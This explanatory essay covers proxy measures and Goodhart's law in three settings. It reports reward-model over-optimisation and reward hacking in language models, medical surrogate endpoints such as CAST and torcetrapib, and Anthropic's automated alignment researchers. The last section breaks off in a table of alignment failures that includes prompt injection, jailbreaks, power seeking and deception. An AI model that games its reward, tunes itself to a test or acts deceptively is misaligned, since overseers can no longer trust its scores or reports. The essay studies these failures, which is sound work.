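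This is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds, which need different remedies.

Regressional Goodhart is the winner's luck described above. Any inexact measure causes it, but the proxy remains useful and more selection still helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

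Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people learned the relationship between proxy and outcome. The three answers are an example. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop tracking wind damage. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolation and warns that it can appear with little warning, because the proxy works well until it fails.

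Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not change the outcome. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano describe a model that could lead to this mistake. Researchers looked for the chemical features that best separated bitter compounds from others, and the top features were parts of sugar rings. Many natural products are bitter, and many also carry sugars. Some sugars do bind to bitter taste receptors, but adding a sugar ring to a molecule may not make it bitter. The feature would help researchers find bitter compounds in the existing collection but would be a poor guide to designing new ones.

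Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. In the usual story, a colonial government in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. AstraZeneca's managers created a milder version when they judged teams by the number of compounds in testing.

Scannell and Bosley's model covers only the first kind, because it holds the correlation fixed no matter how hard developers select. The other kinds can lower the correlation or even reverse it among the top scorers.

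### Measurements of over-optimisation

AI researchers have measured this effect more precisely than drug developers can, because they can repeat an experiment with different amounts of selection. Many language models learn from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for people's preferences.

Gao and colleagues studied how real quality changes as developers optimise that score. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It compared pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model. One method of optimisation was best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the smaller model scores highest.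 The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to produce higher-scoring answers.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The gold score R followed these curves:

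Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For 10 to 10,000 candidates, the expected highest score in the screening model is about 1.3 times d. That model would therefore predict the α term, and β measures the departure from it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and fall to 1.16 with 60,000.

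Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. They attribute most of the eventual decline to extremal Goodhart, because random error of the kind in their shrinkage formula could not produce it. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A larger language model did not over-optimise noticeably more, although they tried only two sizes.

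The gold model was an AI model, so the experiment could not detect faults that the gold model shared with the proxies or cases where it differed from people. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

Later work found a similar decline in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline.

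Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If K is the KL divergence and M the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Optimisation helps at first. Once K reaches about log M, the data cannot support any more improvement, and optimising further risks making the answers worse. Their formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies steeply diminishing returns. Taken literally, it means that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Their mathematical model is close to Scannell and Bosley's because it treats training as a choice among normally distributed answers with limited information about which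 is best.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, had a much worse result. As the model's proxy reward rose during training, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 steps. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only four right that it had previously answered wrongly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so a reader judging by style would have thought the model was improving. The correlation between proxy reward and accuracy was close to zero for much of the training, so the proxy was poor even before heavy optimisation.

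### Incomplete measures and gamed measures

A proxy is incomplete if it leaves out something that matters, as Phase I does by providing little evidence about efficacy. A proxy is gamed when optimisation raises the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for the harmful version, in which the score rises and true quality falls. Reward hacking does not require intent, since training reinforces whatever earns a high score.

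The clearest way to tell an incomplete measure from a gamed one is to measure the same property again by a different method. BEN-2293 and REC-994 also met their safety goals in Phase II, so their good safety results were real. The safety tests were incomplete because they did not measure whether the drugs helped patients, which they did not. A direct check of the legal model's answers showed that they had become worse, so the reward that was supposed to reflect good answers had been gamed.

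A fall in the downstream outcome does not by itself prove gaming. Developers have limited time, so effort spent on one property may come at the expense of another. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements will neglect the qualities those measurements leave out. A drug company that put all its effort into safety could end up with less effective drugs, even if every safety result were accurate.

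The same paper treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents it scores. This helps locate the fault, because replacing the agent will not repair a bad test. But the agent still affects how much harm the fault does. A chemist choosing from a fixed library can exploit an error in a test only if some molecule in the library happens to trigger it. A generative model that designs molecules to score well on a prediction model can search for such errors, and so can an AI agent that writes its own code and experiments.

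Developers with an incomplete proxy need to test the missing property and can still use their existing results, but if the proxy has been gamed, they need a new measurement that the optimisation has not already shaped. Gao and colleagues estimated how much taking new measurements repeatedly would help in reinforcement learning. If developers retrain the reward model on fresh judgements at each of k equal stages, the final gold score rises by βd log k, provided that α and β stay the same throughout. This reduces the loss from over-optimisation but does not reduce ordinary random error, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the stages became too short.

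## How medicine tests whether an early measurement can stand in for patient benefit

Developers can rarely find out how well a laboratory test predicts patient benefit, because they never try most candidates in people. Researchers know more about the measurements that doctors take during trials. For some of these, many trials have recorded both the measurement and what later happened to the patients, so statisticians can check whether a drug's effect on the measurement predicts its effect on the later outcome. This matters most for surrogate endpoints, because a regulator may approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint.

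### Correlation across patients

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are almost four times as likely as others to die of cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, and the FDA approved them for severe or life-threatening cases. According to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, a 1996 review by Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 Americans a year were taking these drugs before any trial had shown that suppressing the beats prevented deaths.

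The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its investigators enrolled only people whose extra beats one of the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. By the final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) attributes 43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo to arrhythmia, the problem the drugs should have prevented. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

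Extra beats predicted death, possibly because a badly damaged heart both produces extra beats and is more likely to fail. Suppressing the beats would then leave the damage in place, which would explain why the drugs did not help. But the drugs also increased deaths, so they must have done some harm themselves.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients with a better marker do better. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more. Researchers can test for the first in any group of patients, but they need a set of randomised trials to test for the second.

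An early measurement can predict how individual patients will do without reliably predicting how much a treatment will help. Some women with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, and if the surgeon then finds no remaining cancer, they have had a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, women with a complete response had less than half the rate of later relapse or death of those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a treatment's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

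Buyse and colleagues suggest several reasons for such a gap. A woman with a milder cancer is more likely both to have a complete response and to survive, whatever drug she takes. A drug may also affect survival in ways that don't involve the tumour. Finally, if doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to women without a complete response, the group that took the worse drug may catch up. This can hide the link between complete response and survival even when a complete response contributes to survival.

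### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the first formal definition of a surrogate. Under this definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually turn this into four conditions, which Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) wrote in symbols in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let f(T|S) be the distribution of T among patients with a given S.

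| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | f(S\|Z) ≠ f(S) |
| The treatment affects the outcome | f(T\|Z) ≠ f(T) |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | f(T\|S) ≠ f(T) |
| Among patients with the same surrogate value, treatment makes no difference to the outcome | f(T\|S, Z) = f(T\|S) |

Correlation across patients satisfies only the third condition. The fourth requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. If extra heartbeats met this condition, patients with the same number of them would face the same risk of death whether or not they were taking encainide.

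Prentice used breast cancer screening to show how demanding this is. Counting deaths takes many years, so researchers might count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying of breast cancer, but narrow enough that women inside it died at the same rate whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition makes the second requirement harder to meet.

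He also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking history might be a good way to compare anti-smoking lessons, but would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers.

The criteria are hard to use. The second condition requires a developer to show that the drug affects the true outcome, and a developer who can show that has little need for a surrogate. No trial can prove the fourth condition, because a remaining effect of treatment may be too small to detect. Statisticians therefore tried to estimate what proportion of a treatment's effect the surrogate explained. When Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues did this for two ovarian cancer trials, they got 134%, with an interval from 73% to 195%.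 *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial designers, still describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues instead proposed treating each trial as one observation. In trial i, the statistician estimates the effect of treatment on the surrogate (αᵢ) and on the outcome (βᵢ) by comparing the treated group with the control group. The second step fits a line through the pairs:

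βᵢ = c + d × αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that α explains. A value of 1 would mean that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and 0 would mean that it is useless for predicting it. The full version of the method also uses each trial's average surrogate value in the control group and allows for the uncertainty in every estimate.

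Here is an invented example with six trials of drugs that lower a marker in the blood.

| Trial | Fall in the marker | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | −2 |
| B | 10% | 4 |
| C | 15% | 3 |
| D | 20% | 10 |
| E | 25% | 8 |
| F | 30% | 13 |

In trial A, two more patients per 1,000 died on the drug than on the comparison treatment. The best-fitting line is

deaths prevented = −3.4 + 0.54 × percentage fall in the marker

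and R² is 0.86. Suppose a new drug lowers the marker by 10%. The line predicts that it will prevent two deaths per 1,000 patients, but the 95% prediction interval runs from five extra deaths to nine prevented. For a drug that lowers the marker by 25%, the prediction is ten deaths prevented, with an interval from three to 17.

Somewhere between these two drugs, the lower end of the interval crosses zero. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, introduced this crossing point because an R² is hard to interpret by itself. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that allows a confident prediction of some effect on the outcome, which in this example is a fall of about 19%. A developer whose drug lowers the marker by only 12% could have a highly significant result on the marker and still not know whether the drug saves lives.

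Six trials are too few to estimate R² with much confidence. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.99. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, puts the minimum for this method at ten trials. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, grades surrogates by the interval for R². According to *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials*, IQWiG rates the association as high only if the lower end is at least 0.72, and as low only if the upper end is at most 0.49. Otherwise the surrogate's validity is unclear, as it is for the invented marker.

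The result also depends on which drugs the trials tested. Suppose a seventh trial tests a drug that has a new mechanism and lowers the marker by 30% but causes ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Adding that trial cuts R² from 0.86 to 0.02. The first six trials contained no evidence of this problem, because none of them tested a drug with that mechanism.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues first applied the method to advanced ovarian cancer, to test whether time to progression could replace survival. They had only four trials, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit. The unit-level R² was 0.94, and they concluded that the surrogate was good enough to use. But some units had only two patients. In such small groups, the same chance differences between patients affect both estimated treatment effects, so part of the 0.94 may reflect the correlation between progression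 time and survival in individual patients. The surrogate also would not have saved much time, since most patients died within a year of progression.

Their other example was a trial in macular degeneration, an eye disease. The surrogate was the change in vision after six months, and the outcome was the same measurement after a year. R² was 0.69, which they considered too low for the earlier test to replace the later one.

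The meta-analytic method is now the gold standard for checking surrogates, according to *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025), but it rests on untestable assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) reports that surrogates often show a strong association across patients, but that the required threshold is hard to reach across trials.

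### How a marker can improve without the patient

Fleming and DeMets described several causal routes by which a surrogate can mislead.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the trial | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The marker is not on the pathway that causes the outcome | The drug changes the marker and leaves the disease alone | Washing nicotine stains off a smoker's fingers does not prevent lung cancer |
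| The disease has other pathways | The drug blocks only the one that the marker reflects | A drug might prevent the harmless prostate cancers that biopsies find, but not the few that kill |
| The drug works through a pathway that the marker misses | The marker shows no benefit, although patients improve | Interferon-gamma in an inherited immune disorder |
| The drug has effects unrelated to the disease | Unseen harm cancels or outweighs the benefit | Sodium fluoride for weak bones |

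The interferon example shows that a bad surrogate can also lead researchers to reject a good drug. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their immune cells swallow bacteria but cannot kill them. Investigators expected interferon-gamma to restore the cells' ability to kill bacteria and originally planned a short trial that would measure only that. Before the trial began, they lengthened it to count infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well the cells killed bacteria in the laboratory, so it would have failed the short trial.

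Fleming and DeMets thought the last route in the table was usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate failed. In a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%, but women taking it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo. The drug made bone denser but also more brittle. The density measurements were accurate, so the proxy was incomplete rather than gamed, in the terms used earlier.

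Torcetrapib is the best-known failure of this kind since their review. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein called CETP. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial in 15,067 people, all of whom took a statin and some of whom also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. The investigators stopped the trial early because the death rate was 58% higher among patients on torcetrapib than among patients on a statin alone (95% interval 14% to 119%). The torcetrapib group also had 25% more major cardiovascular events.

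The cause of the harm is still uncertain. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, which was the obvious explanation, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt balance, and blocking CETP may itself be harmful. An earlier study had measured something closer to the disease, the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries, and found that torcetrapib did not slow it even though cholesterol had changed as expected.

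Cholesterol also shows why a surrogate can work for one drug and fail for another. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of older treatments, which lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. A large Scandinavian trial later found that the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

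In the worst case, which statisticians call the "surrogate paradox", a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment harms patients. Hidden side effects can cause this, and so can averaging over patients who respond differently. Suppose a drug raises a marker by ten points in 80 patients whose health doesn't depend on it, and lowers it by ten points in 20 patients whose health worsens when it falls. The marker rises by six points on average, but those 20 patients get worse and the health of the other 80 doesn't change.

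*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) offers a way to judge this risk when an earlier study measured both the surrogate and the outcome but a new study measured only the surrogate. The method estimates the relationship between the two from the earlier study, generates many altered versions of it, and applies each version to the surrogate values in the new study. The larger the alterations needed to make the drug look harmful, the more secure the favourable result. Researchers still have to judge how large an alteration is plausible, because the new study has no outcome data to settle that. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) extends the approach to cases with several earlier trials.

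### Viral load and blood pressure

The first popular surrogate in HIV trials was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Fleming and DeMets summarise 16 large trials of early HIV drugs. CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of the eight trials in which treatment delayed AIDS or death, and in six of the eight in which it did not. A significant CD4 improvement therefore multiplied the odds that a treatment worked by only 1.17 (7/8 ÷ 6/8).

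One of these trials, Concorde, followed 1,749 symptom-free people with HIV for about three years. Half started zidovudine immediately and half waited until they had symptoms. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher, but almost the same number of people in each group became ill or died (175 and 171). More people died in the immediate group (95 versus 76).

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, turned out to be a much better surrogate. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets worried that new drugs reduced it only briefly, so that even a large fall might not help patients for long. Combinations of drugs then kept the virus suppressed for years, and deaths fell steeply among people who could get them. The FDA now grants full approval to HIV drugs that keep the virus below detectable levels, usually for 48 weeks. Viral load works well as a surrogate because the virus causes the disease and the drugs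 stop it from multiplying, so nearly all of their benefit comes from lowering viral load. Lasting suppression is also a better surrogate than a short-term fall. Viral load still does not measure a drug's side effects.

Blood pressure has a longer record as a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets cite a large trial in which stepped treatment, starting with diuretics, reduced total deaths by 17% in people with mild high blood pressure. Another trial confirmed that low-dose diuretics reduced strokes and heart attacks in older people. But Fleming and DeMets did not trust the surrogate for newer drugs, and feared that one class, calcium channel blockers, might cause heart attacks. Later trials largely removed that fear, and regulators still approve drugs for high blood pressure based on their effect on it.

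Blood pressure is a trusted surrogate because many different drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. Since these drugs work through several unrelated mechanisms, the benefit probably comes from the lower pressure. Even so, alpha-blockers, an older class of blood pressure drugs, protected patients less well against heart failure than a diuretic did.

### Progression-free survival in cancer

Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Trials that use it need fewer patients and less time than trials that wait for deaths, and the result isn't affected when patients switch treatment after their cancer grows. A longer period without growth may also be a benefit in itself, if the patient feels better during it. Researchers disagree about whether longer progression-free survival predicts longer life.

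The figures Buyse and colleagues collected in 2022 show how much the answer varies between surrogates and over time. Disease-free survival, in the second row, is the time from apparently successful surgery until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The last column shows the result of applying the IQWiG cut-offs to the intervals.

| Surrogate and outcome | Disease | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Strength |
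|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response, for relapse or death | Operable breast cancer | 12 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) | Low |
| Disease-free survival, for survival | Early HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) | Unclear |
| Progression-free survival, for survival (older trials) | Advanced colorectal cancer | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) | High |
| Progression-free survival, for survival (later analysis) | Advanced colorectal cancer | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) | Unclear |

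Progression-free survival looked like an almost perfect surrogate for overall survival in colorectal cancer when the only drugs available after progression were based on fluorouracil. Once doctors had more treatments that worked after progression, overall survival depended more on those treatments, and R² fell by half. A surrogate can therefore lose its value when medical practice changes, even if the disease and the measurement stay the same.

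Disease-free survival has been a more reliable surrogate. In HER2-positive breast cancer, it takes about six years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so the surrogate could halve the length of a trial. It still does not meet the German cut-off, and the R² of 0.85 comes from an analysis that left out one outlying trial. The evidence is stronger in colorectal cancer. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* reviewed 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates published before July 2024. Only disease-free survival consistently had high-quality evidence, with a median R² of 0.92. Progression-free survival and tumour shrinkage were low-quality surrogates once the cancer had spread.

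Results for some other cancers are weaker. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* found a moderate association across patients but not enough evidence across trials to validate progression-free survival. Targeted Oncology reports that an analysis of 25 rectal cancer trials, with nearly 12,000 patients, found no trial-level link between complete response and survival.

Tumour shrinkage can fail as a stand-in for survival in the same way. Fleming and DeMets describe a pooled analysis of almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer. Adding leucovorin to fluorouracil raised the share of patients whose tumours shrank from 11% to 23%, but survival hardly changed.

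*Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed studies that tested this surrogate and judged that 32% of them drew inappropriate conclusions about it. It also warned that unpublished trials could distort the estimates in a direction that is hard to predict.

### Amyloid in Alzheimer's disease

Amyloid is a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 Biogen stopped both Phase III trials of aducanumab, an antibody that clears these plaques, because the trials looked likely to fail. A fuller analysis then found slower decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 because it cleared plaques, a surrogate for patient benefit, although the trial evidence on that benefit was contradictory. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 without completing the confirmatory trial.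 Hsiao and colleagues present aducanumab as a surrogate failure and write that later results showed no effect on patients, but the contradictory results came before the approval.

Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, have strengthened the case for using amyloid as a stand-in for patient benefit. Both clear amyloid plaques and slowed decline in large Phase III trials. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab were 0.45 points better off than those on placebo on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. This benefit is small, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. Both drugs can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, which a plaque measurement does not capture.

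Another antibody, gantenerumab, cleared less plaque than its developers had expected and did not significantly slow decline. Supporters of amyloid as a surrogate conclude that a drug has to remove most of the plaque before patients benefit, meaning that the surrogate threshold effect is high. Sceptics conclude that amyloid is only one of several causes of decline by the time people have symptoms. Both could be right, and on either view, evidence that a drug clears some plaque is not enough to show that it helps patients.

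### Accelerated approval

The FDA created its accelerated approval programme in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while they waited for trials to finish. A drug for a serious disease can qualify if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, a much lower standard than trial-level validation. The developer must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the developer does not pursue it.

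Under this standard, the FDA accepts complete response in breast cancer despite its R² of 0.03, but wants evidence on long-term outcomes before granting full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position statistically ambiguous but tenable for doctors, who can use the response to decide on further treatment.

The case for accepting a weak surrogate depends on what patients lose by waiting. Suppose a drug saves b lives per 1,000 patients if it works and costs h lives per 1,000 if it does not, and let p be the probability that it works. Approving it before the confirmatory trial saves lives on average if

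p > h ÷ (b + h)

For a deadly disease, b might be 100 and h might be 10. Early approval is then worthwhile if the drug has more than a 9% chance of working, and even a poor surrogate could justify that much confidence. In CAST, however, only 35 per 1,000 patients died on placebo, so a drug that prevented a third of those deaths would have saved about 12 lives per 1,000. The drugs tested instead caused 48 extra deaths per 1,000. With those figures, early approval would have required about an 80% chance that the drugs worked, and correlation across patients could not justify that much confidence.

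The calculation assumes that a confirmatory trial follows and that regulators act on the result. Fleming and DeMets describe an early case where this worked under a similar conditional approval. The FDA approved flosequinan, a heart failure drug, because it helped patients exercise, on condition that its maker complete a trial that counted deaths. The drug raised the risk of death by 43%, and the company withdrew it. Patients had taken a harmful drug in the meantime, but the condition limited how long they took it.

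Confirmation is often slower and less conclusive. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (JAMA, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 29 had full approval, ten had lost their approval and seven were still waiting. Only 20 of the 46 had a confirmatory trial showing that the drug helped patients live longer or better. The other 26 may still have helped patients, because some trials were unfinished and others did not measure those outcomes.

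Approval can delay finding out whether a drug helps patients. Once doctors can prescribe it, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and the company has sales to lose if the trial fails. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report its confirmatory trial of aducanumab. A law passed in December 2022 is meant to shorten such delays. It lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, requires developers to report progress about every six months, and gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

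The law does not require the confirmatory trial to measure survival. Liu and colleagues also examined 48 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted to full approval by 2023. The FDA based 19 of the conversions on longer survival and 21 on progression-free survival, so in many cases the confirmatory evidence was an improvement in another surrogate.

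## What automated alignment researchers have achieved, and on which measures

Alignment researchers also tend to confirm a gain on one proxy by looking for a gain on another. Two experiments at Anthropic are among the most complete public tests of AI agents doing alignment research. In both, the automated alignment researchers (AARs) scored higher than human researchers on the measure they were optimising, but the extent to which the gain carried over to other measures varied widely.

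### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment concerns a problem that may arise once AI models become more capable than people. If a model does work that people cannot follow, the human judgements used to train it will contain many mistakes, and the model may learn them. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model takes the place of people. The weak model labels examples, a stronger model is trained on those labels, and the researchers measure how far the stronger model surpasses the weak one.

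In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a team of AARs working on this problem. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's performance − teacher's performance) ÷ (performance with correct labels − teacher's performance)

"Performance with correct labels" is how well the same student does when trained on the true answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that learns from the teacher and is right 75% of the time has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75. One point of accuracy equals 0.05 of PGR here, so small errors in measuring accuracy become larger errors in the PGR.

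The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Both are very small by current standards. Wen and colleagues chose them because the gap between them is large and each training run takes less than two hours. In the main task, the model reads two replies to a user and picks the better one. Some test questions came from the same collections as the training data and some from different ones.

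Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code. They could not see the correct labels, but could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. Their best PGR was 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

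The human baseline was probably not very hard to beat. One of the agents' simpler methods trains the student on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. It reached 0.68, almost three times the baseline, even though it is close to one of the four methods the researchers had tuned. The agents were also free to invent methods, while the researchers worked from published ones. The two efforts may have cost about the same. If both researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them, which would cost about $17,000 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid human researchers in a later experiment.

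The agents could make unlimited submissions to the chat test and tune their methods to it, so it was not strictly a held-out test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made it a validation set, meaning data that developers use to choose between versions of a method. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of many scores. Results on other tasks are a fairer guide to what the agents had found.

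### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods that the agents had developed for chat and tried them on checking mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's news post about the experiment, reports that the top-scoring method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before any training, and those guesses were much weaker for code.

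The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method works on more than one data set, but it comes from the same pair of small models. The next trial used Anthropic's own training system and a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

The method for this trial estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. It has the untrained student compare the two replies several times, with different wordings and in both orders, and combines these answers with the teacher's confidence. It then corrects the labels, trains the student on them, uses the trained student to improve the corrections, and repeats. With the Qwen models, this method had a PGR of 0.78. On Sonnet 4, the best version gained 0.5 points on a held-out test of which replies are more helpful, which is within the noise.

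Accounts differ on how good the method tried on a production model was. Wen and colleagues' technical post calls it one of the top-performing ideas, while Anthropic's news post calls it the agents' "most effective method". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed in production. The technical post is the better source because it names the method and gives its score. There is thus no reported trial of the 0.97 method on a production model, so the disappointing result is weaker evidence against the agents' best work than the news coverage implies.

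Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit Sonnet 4's existing knowledge. They asked it to answer with a single letter, A or B, and the preferences they measured this way were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Letting the model reason before answering might have given a stronger signal. They also tried only one idea, and their result was within the noise, so it does not rule out a small real gain.

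The less favourable explanation is that the agents' methods exploit features of the models and data the agents developed them on. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to happen. The two explanations overlap, since the method works only if an untrained model's guesses contain useful information, and developers may not know whether that is true of a new model and data set until they try. The failure on code had a similar cause. Better questioning might make the method work on Sonnet 4, but a method that needs new engineering for every model is less useful than its PGR suggests.

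### Ten alignment failures

PGR measures how well a training method copes with bad labels, not whether the resulting model behaves safely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured behaviour directly. They chose ten alignment failures that already had benchmarks and kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

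| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Content of the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | A new data set in which the user keeps pushing |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | A different family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
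| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Deception | Contradicts under pressure what it states otherwise | A new kind of incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Stories about two people in other occupations |
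| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | Cases under the EU's data protection law |
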